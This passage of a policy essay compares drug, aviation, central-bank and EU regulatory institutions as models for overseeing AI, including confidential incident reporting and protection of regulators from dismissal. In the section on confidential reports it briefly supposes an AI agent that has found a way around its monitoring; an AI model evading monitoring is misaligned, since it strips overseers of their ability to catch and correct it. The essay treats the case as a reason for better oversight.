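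A new AI agency would start without a record like Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. The FDA had reviewed new drugs for 24 years before Congress gave it the full power to refuse them. The new agency's political superiors could also delay one company's model and hurry another's, as officials did with drugs in 2025.

The law that Kelsey worked under may be a better starting point for AI regulation than the one she inspired. A developer would submit its evidence, and the agency would have a fixed period to object in writing. If it did not object, the developer could release the model. Officials could not block a release by doing nothing, and anyone could examine their reasons for objecting. The drawback is that an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. In 1960, the 60-day review period protected Americans only because Kelsey kept restarting it.

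## Aviation safety: three bodies with different powers

The FDA both judges drugs and can keep them off the market, but American aviation divides such work among three bodies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, certifies aircraft and pilots, and can impose fines or ground them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses and can't punish anyone. Their history offers some evidence on whether the body that finds facts should also punish.

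### Why pilots would not tell the FAA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots told their company, which warned all its other pilots. There was no system for warning other airlines.

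The FAA started a national reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised not to discipline people over incidents they reported promptly, unless the incident involved a crime, an accident, gross negligence, or reckless or wilful conduct. Hardly anyone used it. Pilots and controllers had already been through an FAA scheme for reporting near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that the FAA withdrew that scheme's promise of immunity after about a year, and reports dried up. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out near-miss data they had given it.

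The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA did research on aviation safety but could not fine a pilot or suspend a licence. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold. Billings, one of its founders, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. NASA sent 130 bulletins about possible hazards and got 108 replies, 70 of which concerned problems that someone was already acting on.

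The FAA's own programme had also offered to waive punishment, so the waiver alone can't explain the increase. The obvious explanation is that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA, but support from the main pilots' and controllers' organisations must also have helped. They agreed to recommend ASRS to their members before it opened, after the FAA accepted that the database would not name airlines or aircraft models. Most of them had opposed the FAA's own programme, so NASA's involvement probably helped to win them over.

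### What a report protects a pilot from

Each ASRS form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then delete anything that could identify a person or company, return the strip as a receipt and destroy the original. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, both with the reporter's name attached. Nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

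In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, then director of ASRS, distinguishes two protections. "Use immunity" means the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone. "Transactional immunity" means the FAA will not punish a reported violation even if it learns of it some other way. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

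Under the FAA's current rules, it can still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

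Judges do apply the exceptions. AOPA's *Legal Briefing*, from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a pilot who took off and climbed into cloud without contacting anybody. A judge ruled that this was not accidental and suspended the pilot for 240 days despite the report.

The waiver is valuable to pilots only because the FAA can punish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 and the FAA has a 2% chance of discovering the mistake on its own. If reports went to the FAA without any waiver, a selfish pilot would keep quiet, because reporting would cost $20,000 and silence only $400 on average. A confidential report takes half an hour to fill in, and the waiver removes the $400 risk. So NASA's lack of enforcement power makes people willing to talk to it, but part of the reason they report is that the FAA has that power.

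### The fight over immunity

The original waiver protected everyone involved in an incident, no matter who reported it. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced he would abolish the waiver. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

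Pilots, controllers and John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA, objected. As Eisenbraun recounts, Burton found that 28% of the cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed, and he blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. In a compromise that summer, the two sides limited the waiver to the person who filed the report, and at first each person could benefit from it only once.

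Critics had warned that reports would fall if the FAA weakened the waiver. Before the change, ASRS was receiving more than 5,000 a year. By 1997 it was receiving 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a total of 106,087 for 2023, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Online forms and reports forwarded by airlines explain some of this growth, but the broad waiver can't have been as vital as its defenders thought. Confidentiality, which the compromise didn't change, was probably more important.

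The number of reports does not show how dangerous flying is. NASA gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and it can't tell whether these are most of the cases or a small fraction.

NASA also has to persuade others to fix what it finds. In one early case, two pilots reported that controllers at Las Vegas had sent them at 3,500 feet into an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. But in 1979 the FAA's regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from ASRS. They had an interest in saying so, just as NASA and the pilots' organisations had an interest in praising the system.

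### The NTSB: advice without orders

The NTSB has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can subpoena evidence, and it publishes a finding on the probable cause of each crash it investigates. The Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if it rejects one.

Recipients have adopted roughly four in five of the NTSB's recommendations. That is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone, but the figure has the same weakness as a court's compliance record, because some of the advice was probably easy to accept. It also counts advice that took decades to have any effect. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began calling for systems that stop a train automatically. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people,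 and the railways finished installing them in 2020. In 1996, after a fuel tank explosion on TWA Flight 800 killed 230 people, the NTSB asked for measures to keep tank vapours from igniting. The FAA didn't make a rule until 2008.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Since 2008, the NTSB had been recommending equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. It also found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had access to this data but had not acted on the pattern. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still urging Congress to settle a months-long standoff over competing safety measures. In August, six months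 after the board's final recommendations, the Washington Post's *After deadly DCA crash, changes have been slow to come, official says* (2026) described similar delays.

American law separates the NTSB's findings from compensation as well as punishment. Nobody may use the board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. This gives companies less reason to fight over the board's conclusions. The board also lets manufacturers and airlines take part in investigations, because they know the equipment best, but it excludes their lawyers. Taking part gives companies a chance to influence an inquiry into their own mistakes, and victims' families have no such role.

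Weak powers have not protected the board from political pressure. On 5 May 2025 President Trump fired its vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, without explanation. Democracy Forward, which represents Brown in court, points out that the law lets a president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The administration argued that this protection is unconstitutional, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reports that the Senate confirmed Brown's replacement, an American Airlines executive, by 50 votes to 45 along party lines.

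In March 2026 the White House fired a second member, Todd Inman, who had been the lead board member at the scene of the Washington collision. The White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*). Inman, a Republican, denied it all. In June the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Then another member announced his retirement, which would leave three members by October unless someone filled a seat (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*).

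There is no public evidence that the dismissals changed a finding. But the board often has to criticise other parts of the government, and its members now know that the president may remove them. If people stop believing its findings, it has no other power to rely on.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long delegated some of the work to employees of the manufacturer. The company pays these employees, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's standards. The FAA used to appoint them individually, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 40 staff.

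The 737 MAX was an updated version of an old aircraft, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, so it had a reason to make the software seem minor.

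Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing did not disclose a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react to a software fault, which he considered catastrophic.

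By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing. That year, 39% of the employees who answered an internal Boeing survey about this work said they had felt undue pressure.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to such a fault. In December it estimated that the software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

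China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union did so the day after that. The FAA said it had no basis for grounding it, then did so on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the crashes. By then most of the world had already grounded it. Regulators elsewhere had usually accepted the FAA's approval of an American aircraft with limited checks of their own, but this time the European regulator insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and Europe followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

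Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound. That September, Democrats on the House transportation committee blamed conflicts of interest among Boeing's representatives and poor oversight by the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged. Deception can defeat even a regulator that does all its own checks, as the makers of the cholesterol drug MER/29 showed. But an FAA engineer who had personally assessed MCAS would have been more likely to ask why its limit had quadrupled.

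### How much delegation has returned

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now must approve each company employee who does work on the agency's behalf, and managers who pressure these employees can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose details of software that can affect how an aircraft flies. The FAA must also review new and critical design features itself before it delegates any work on them.

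The law left delegation in place, and Boeing's employees kept approving much of the company's design work. But the FAA took back the job of inspecting each finished plane and issuing its final certificate, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA still renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in 2025. That September it let the company issue some of the final certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks.

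The alternating weeks are a sensible compromise, since FAA inspectors still see finished aircraft and can compare them with the ones Boeing passes. But Boeing knows which weeks are its own, so an unpredictable schedule would be a better check, for the same reason that random re-checks helped in Gujarat.

### Confidential reports about AI

AI developers already have some duties to report serious incidents to government, for example in California. A confidential system could also collect reports of near misses. Suppose an engineer notices that an AI agent has found a way around its monitoring but has done no harm. The developer can fix its own product and say nothing, as United did, while its rivals' agents have the same weakness. If the engineer could report the problem to a neutral body, that body could warn the rivals without naming the source.

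CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, has the expertise to receive such reports. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5. Developers could distrust it for the same reason pilots distrusted the FAA. It would be better to send the reports to a research agency outside the department and bar enforcers by law from using them.

Anonymity would be much harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, from a huge workforce whose members often make similar mistakes. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and perhaps a dozen people know about a particular failure, so their employer could identify the source from the technical details alone. These employees also have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so waiving government penalties would do little for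 them. They would need protection against dismissal and lawsuits for breaking confidentiality agreements.

NASA's exceptions would also be worth copying. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model should not escape a penalty by reporting it, and someone has to investigate any incident that causes serious harm. The confidential system would then handle near misses, an investigator would handle the harmful incidents, and a separate regulator could act on evidence from other sources.

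### Relying on developers' own tests

An AI oversight body will have to rely on developers for much of its testing, as the FAA relies on Boeing, because developers have most of the experts and computing power. The 737 MAX case suggests that developers should not run the tests for the worst dangers. The body would also need enough experts of its own to know what to ask, and the right to speak to the developer's testers without their managers present.

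An AI oversight body should also require developers to report changes made after the tests, and make sure those reports reach the officials who relied on the old results. Boeing's original description of MCAS was accurate when the company gave it. An AI developer could likewise test a model honestly and later let it use new tools or run for longer without supervision. The safety report would then describe a weaker system than the one in use.

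## The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission: protection from dismissal

When President Trump fired Alvin Brown from the National Transportation Safety Board, the law allowed dismissal only for neglect of duty or similar failings. Congress gave the heads of dozens of agencies this kind of protection. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended it for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, but kept it for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The law would probably treat a federal AI regulator like the FTC, so its designers need to know how much the protection helped and what could replace it.

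### Why a government would tie its own hands

During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Congress realised "it would have to tie its own hands" to solve the problem. Congress gave the power to create money to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders.

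The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why even a well-meaning government might need to do this. The best policy to promise in advance may no longer be the best policy when the time comes to carry it out, a problem they called time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain may announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But people know that the government will want to protect the houses once they are up, so they build anyway.

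Inflation poses the same problem. Suppose workers and employers agree on wages for the year according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap and companies hire more people, which voters like. Voters dislike inflation itself, and dislike it more the higher it gets. In a simple version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the government's payoff is

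payoff = 4 × (inflation − expected inflation) − ½ × inflation²

with inflation in per cent. (The 4, which measures how much the government values extra jobs, is invented.)

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 0% | −16 |

If people believe a promise of 0% inflation, the government gains by breaking it. If they expect 4%, keeping prices stable would put people out of work, so the government again prefers 4%. People can work this out, so they expect 4%, and the government gets inflation, no extra jobs and a payoff of −8. It would do better if it could make people believe the promise of 0%. One way is to give the decision to someone who gains nothing from a boom and whom the government can't fire for refusing to create one.

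The political scientist Giandomenico Majone extended this argument from central banks to regulators in the 1990s. Elected politicians hold office for a few years and can't bind their successors, so companies and citizens have reason to doubt their long-term promises. A regulator that wants what the politicians want adds no credibility, so politicians have to appoint one that will sometimes defy them. Majone limited the argument to policies that can leave society as a whole better off. He thought elected politicians should keep control of decisions that mainly take from one group and give to another.

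AI oversight involves promises of this kind. A government may intend to stop dangerous models, but stopping one causes greater losses once its developer has spent billions and customers depend on it. Developers who expect officials to give in have less reason to be careful. A promise of leniency has the same weakness, as the FAA found after it went back on its offer of immunity to pilots.

### Whether insulation works

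Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. In Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, inflation averaged about 3% a year. It averaged more than 7% in New Zealand and Spain, whose central banks were among the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no such pattern, so low inflation did not seem to bring slower growth or higher unemployment.

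In some countries, a central bank's legal independence is a poor guide to its independence in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that, across 72 countries, legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the rich ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where the head of the central bank changed often, whatever the law said about the job.

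The main weakness of this research is that independence and low inflation may have a common cause. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that politically powerful banks and other lenders obtain both. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have insisted on stable prices even without an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence no longer predicted lower inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade.

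A sudden change in one country gives better evidence. In May 1997, days after winning an election, Britain's new government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Bond prices implied that investors cut their forecasts of long-run inflation by roughly half a percentage point. Britons' attitudes to inflation can't have changed overnight, so the reform itself probably had some effect. But investors also learned something from the reform about a government they did not yet know.

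Other research examines the effects of political pressure on a central bank. Richard Nixon wanted a boom before the 1972 election, and White House tapes recorded him pressing the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy. The economist Thomas Drechsel used archives to count contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Because contact does not always involve pressure, Drechsel used what historians know about Nixon and Burns to distinguish the two. He estimated that pressure like Nixon's permanently raises prices by several per cent without increasing output. This result is close to the third row of the table.

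Nixon could not lawfully have removed Burns from the board without cause, but Burns still kept monetary policy loose. He also had his own economic reasons for doing so. A president can still telephone officials, complain and leak to the press, so protection from dismissal works best for officials who already want to resist.

Evidence on regulators is thinner. In a 2006 study of 28 developing countries, John Cubbin and Jon Stern found that countries tended to have more electricity generating capacity per person when they had better regulatory institutions, including a regulator separate from the ministry. That fits Majone's argument, because investors fear that politicians will force prices down once a power station is built. But this finding is about investment, and it is much less clear whether insulating a safety regulator from politicians makes it more accurate or better at preventing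 accidents.

### How the FTC lost its protection

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Seven years later Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed his policies. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and exercised none of the president's executive power, so Congress could limit the grounds on which a president could dismiss its commissioners.

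For decades Congress relied on that ruling when it created new agencies. *A President Unbound*, a law review article critical of the 2026 ruling, recounts that the Court went further in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), voting 7–1 to let Congress restrict the dismissal of a prosecutor who investigated senior officials.

The Court changed direction in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), which concerned the regulator of company auditors. Only the SEC could remove the PCAOB's members, and only for cause. Everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove the SEC's commissioners only for cause too. The Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection by 5–4 but let the board keep operating. In *Seila Law* (2020) it ended protection for the sole director of the consumer finance agency. Neither ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, but together they largely confined it to agencies run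 by several commissioners.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't accuse them of wrongdoing, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC issues binding rules, judges violations itself and sues companies, in one case obtaining a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. He held that these are executive powers, so the officials who use them must be removable at will, and he overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

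The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. If the SEC is one of these commissions, the president can dismiss its commissioners, who in turn can dismiss the PCAOB's members.

### Accountability and misuse

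Roberts argued that Americans elect one president, and if the president can't remove the people who enforce the law, voters don't know whom to hold responsible when they enforce it badly. He also argued that protection from dismissal doesn't free officials from politics, because in practice they often come to depend more on Congress. In Mark Bovens's terms, a forum, the body an official answers to, must be able to impose consequences, and dismissal is the most obvious one.

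Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed, used Humphrey as evidence. Humphrey was a former congressman with ties to timber companies that had suffered from an FTC investigation, and he seems to have got the job through loyalty to his party. Neutral experts were supposed to run independent agencies, but the protection from dismissal covered a partisan, and it would equally cover a captured regulator.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, could steer it through the budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. But they couldn't fire a commissioner for refusing to pursue an enemy or spare a friend. She argued that the ruling also weakens other safeguards, such as laws requiring members from both parties, because a president can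 now fire every member from the other party.

Gorsuch saw much the same danger, though he voted with the majority. He imagined a company out of favour with the White House that survives one agency's investigation, then faces a hostile rule from a second and prosecution for a new crime defined by a third. He would rather return agencies' lawmaking powers to Congress and their judicial powers to the courts than protect agency heads from dismissal.

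The accountability argument for letting a president dismiss AI regulators is weakest when a decision concerns one company. Voters judge a president's whole record every four years, and few will change their vote because he spared one developer's model or blocked another's. The developer, however, will notice immediately and may try to please him. But the case for fully insulating an AI regulator is also weaker than the case for an independent central bank, because AI safety has no measure like the published inflation figures that anyone can compare with the Federal Reserve's record. An insulated AI regulator could therefore fail for years before outsiders could prove it.

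### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, head of the federal housing finance agency, publicly accused Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Cook denies committing fraud. Within half an hour of the accusation, President Trump posted that she must resign, and five days later he announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111 years.

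The Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *Cook* to leave Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Chief Justice Roberts held that before removing a governor, the president must at least explain the evidence, offer a way to respond and set a deadline. The president doesn't have to hold an in-person hearing, but a social media post is not enough.

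Roberts did not define "cause". He wrote that it requires a substantial reason, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. He also wrote that wanting a more agreeable governor doesn't qualify. The ruling left Trump free to try again, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted. The Court also didn't decide whether Cook had done anything wrong.

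The Federal Reserve can fine banks, so Roberts needed a reason to treat it differently from the FTC. He pointed to the two national banks that early Congresses had set up outside the president's control, because even a suspicion of political meddling with money could do damage. Sotomayor, who joined him in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why this reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. Economics provides no obvious reason for the limit, since Kydland and Prescott's argument covers flood defences as well as money.

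The four dissenters in *Cook* had different objections. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that only Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution lets a president remove governors at will. Samuel Alito and Gorsuch thought the Court should have settled the request with a brief order the previous autumn. Amy Coney Barrett thought the lower court's order interfered too much with the president's removal power.

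Within weeks, the administration renewed its effort to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor*, 2026). In October, Trump set up a committee to investigate her and ordered a White House hearing (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (PBS News, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). In November, Cook declined to appear, saying the outcome was predetermined (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

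The protection has so far kept Cook in office for more than a year after Trump tried to fire her, but it has taken a long legal fight. A right to respond offers less protection when the person who wants the dismissal also chooses the panel. It may be useful mainly because it creates a record for judges to examine later.

### What remains for an AI regulator

A federal AI regulator that wrote rules, ruled on violations or sued developers would be using what the Court now calls executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its heads at will. (The Commerce Secretary, who would gain the power to stop models under one federal proposal, has never been protected from dismissal.) Congress could still write a protection into the law, but that might give developers grounds to challenge the regulator's orders. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to bring similar challenges against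 existing agencies. Putting the regulator inside the Federal Reserve would not be an easy solution either, because Roberts declined, in a footnote to *Cook*, to endorse giving the central bank new powers remote from monetary policy.

The best-tested substitute for protection from dismissal is a duty to give reasons and keep records that courts enforce. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or lacks support in the record. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a Commerce Secretary's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the reason he gave was a pretext. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. A president can replace a regulator who won't halt a company's model, but the successor still needs enough evidence to defend the halt in court.

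Court review has two large gaps. The first is export controls, which the government used against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The second is that courts rarely review a decision to do nothing. The Supreme Court held in 1985, in a case about the Food and Drug Administration, that agencies generally have discretion over whether to enforce the law. Review therefore protects a developer from an unjustified halt better than it protects the public from a regulator that is lenient with the president's friends. An AI law could narrow the second gap by setting a court-enforceable deadline for a written decision on each model.

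Congress could also make it harder for an agency to act on one party's wishes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present (a quorum) or a vote larger than a simple majority. But even familiar quorum rules can help a president who wants an agency to do nothing. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump's firing of a member left it without a quorum. Requiring votes from both parties has a similar weakness, and nobody has tested such a rule since *Slaughter*.

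A body that only investigates and informs Congress might still have leaders who are protected from dismissal, since Roberts left room for offices that merely help Congress legislate. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, is the obvious model. The president can't fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could test AI models, publish its findings and report to Congress on whether the enforcer acted on them. It would answer to Congress, so it would be accountable without depending on the president.

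It is unclear how the office would get access to AI models, since developers could refuse a voluntary request. If the office could compel them, a court might decide that it was using executive power, because Roberts described investigative as well as prosecutorial powers as executive. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, among the agencies that may lose their independence. Congress could reduce the risk by having its own committees issue the subpoenas, but then the testers would need politicians' support for each contested inspection.

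Protection for staff below the top is uncertain too. Older rulings let Congress limit the dismissal of some lower-ranking officials, and the Court did not say in *Slaughter* whether those rulings still stand. A chief scientist whom the president couldn't fire would be useful, especially if the law required that person to sign and publish test results, but relying on that protection would be unwise for now.

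State bodies are legally more secure than federal ones, because the constitutional clause behind *Slaughter* concerns only federal executive power. A state can give its AI regulator fixed terms and protection from dismissal if its constitution allows it, and no president can fire that regulator. But Congress can override state law, and a small state may have little leverage over a developer based elsewhere. How far one state can go in controlling a model sold nationwide is largely untested.

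A president cannot dismiss the leaders of a private body that chooses its own, but courts may treat a body as part of the government even if Congress calls it private. Congress called the PCAOB a private nonprofit corporation, but the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government in 2010 because the SEC appointed its members and it wielded public power. Lower courts have disagreed about how much regulatory power Congress may give to a private body, notably in recent cases about horse racing. A private verifier that only issues findings should be safer from such legal challenges than one that can fine a developer. But if the verifier needs a federal licence, the president can still pressure it through the agency that grants the licence.

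## The EU AI Office: fines and recalls inside a political executive

The EU's AI Office, which polices the makers of the largest AI models, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not a separate legal entity. It works under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. When the office fines a developer or recalls a model, the decision is legally the Commission's. This is nearly the opposite of the American approach, which for most of a century kept the heads of some regulators outside the president's control.

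The office enforces the part of the EU's 2024 AI Act that covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. Unlike drug companies, they don't need approval before release. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls significant.

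### From questions to recalls

The act lists the powers roughly in order of severity. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer for ignoring it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers can get as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code, the computers that run the model, and the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves). The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the testers do. The leak of inspection plans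 to KPMG showed why this precaution is sensible.

The Commission chooses these experts, so a developer can't pick a lenient one. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months, and each expert must declare their interests. The developer can object to an expert who isn't independent. But the regulation doesn't automatically exclude someone who has recently worked for a developer, perhaps because so few people can do this kind of testing.

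The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of corrective measures: complying with the basic duties, reducing a risk that an evaluation has found, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it away from customers who already have it. A recall would work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but much less well for one whose weights people have downloaded, because they can keep their copies. Before it asks for any of these measures, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

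The act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the act requires fines to be proportionate. The European Commission's *Article 101* page shows that the same maximum applies to breaking the safety rules, misleading the Commission, and denying it access to a model.

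### The right to reply

Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the evidence in full if they promise not to share it with their client.

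The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU courts do use such powers against the Commission, but the process can be slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position, and judges annulled the fine in 2022.

Corrective measures need a faster procedure. According to the act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, developers have the procedural rights that EU law already gives to sellers of other products. Under those rules, a regulator must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least 10 working days for a reply, but it can act without waiting for one if the danger is urgent. The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the act.

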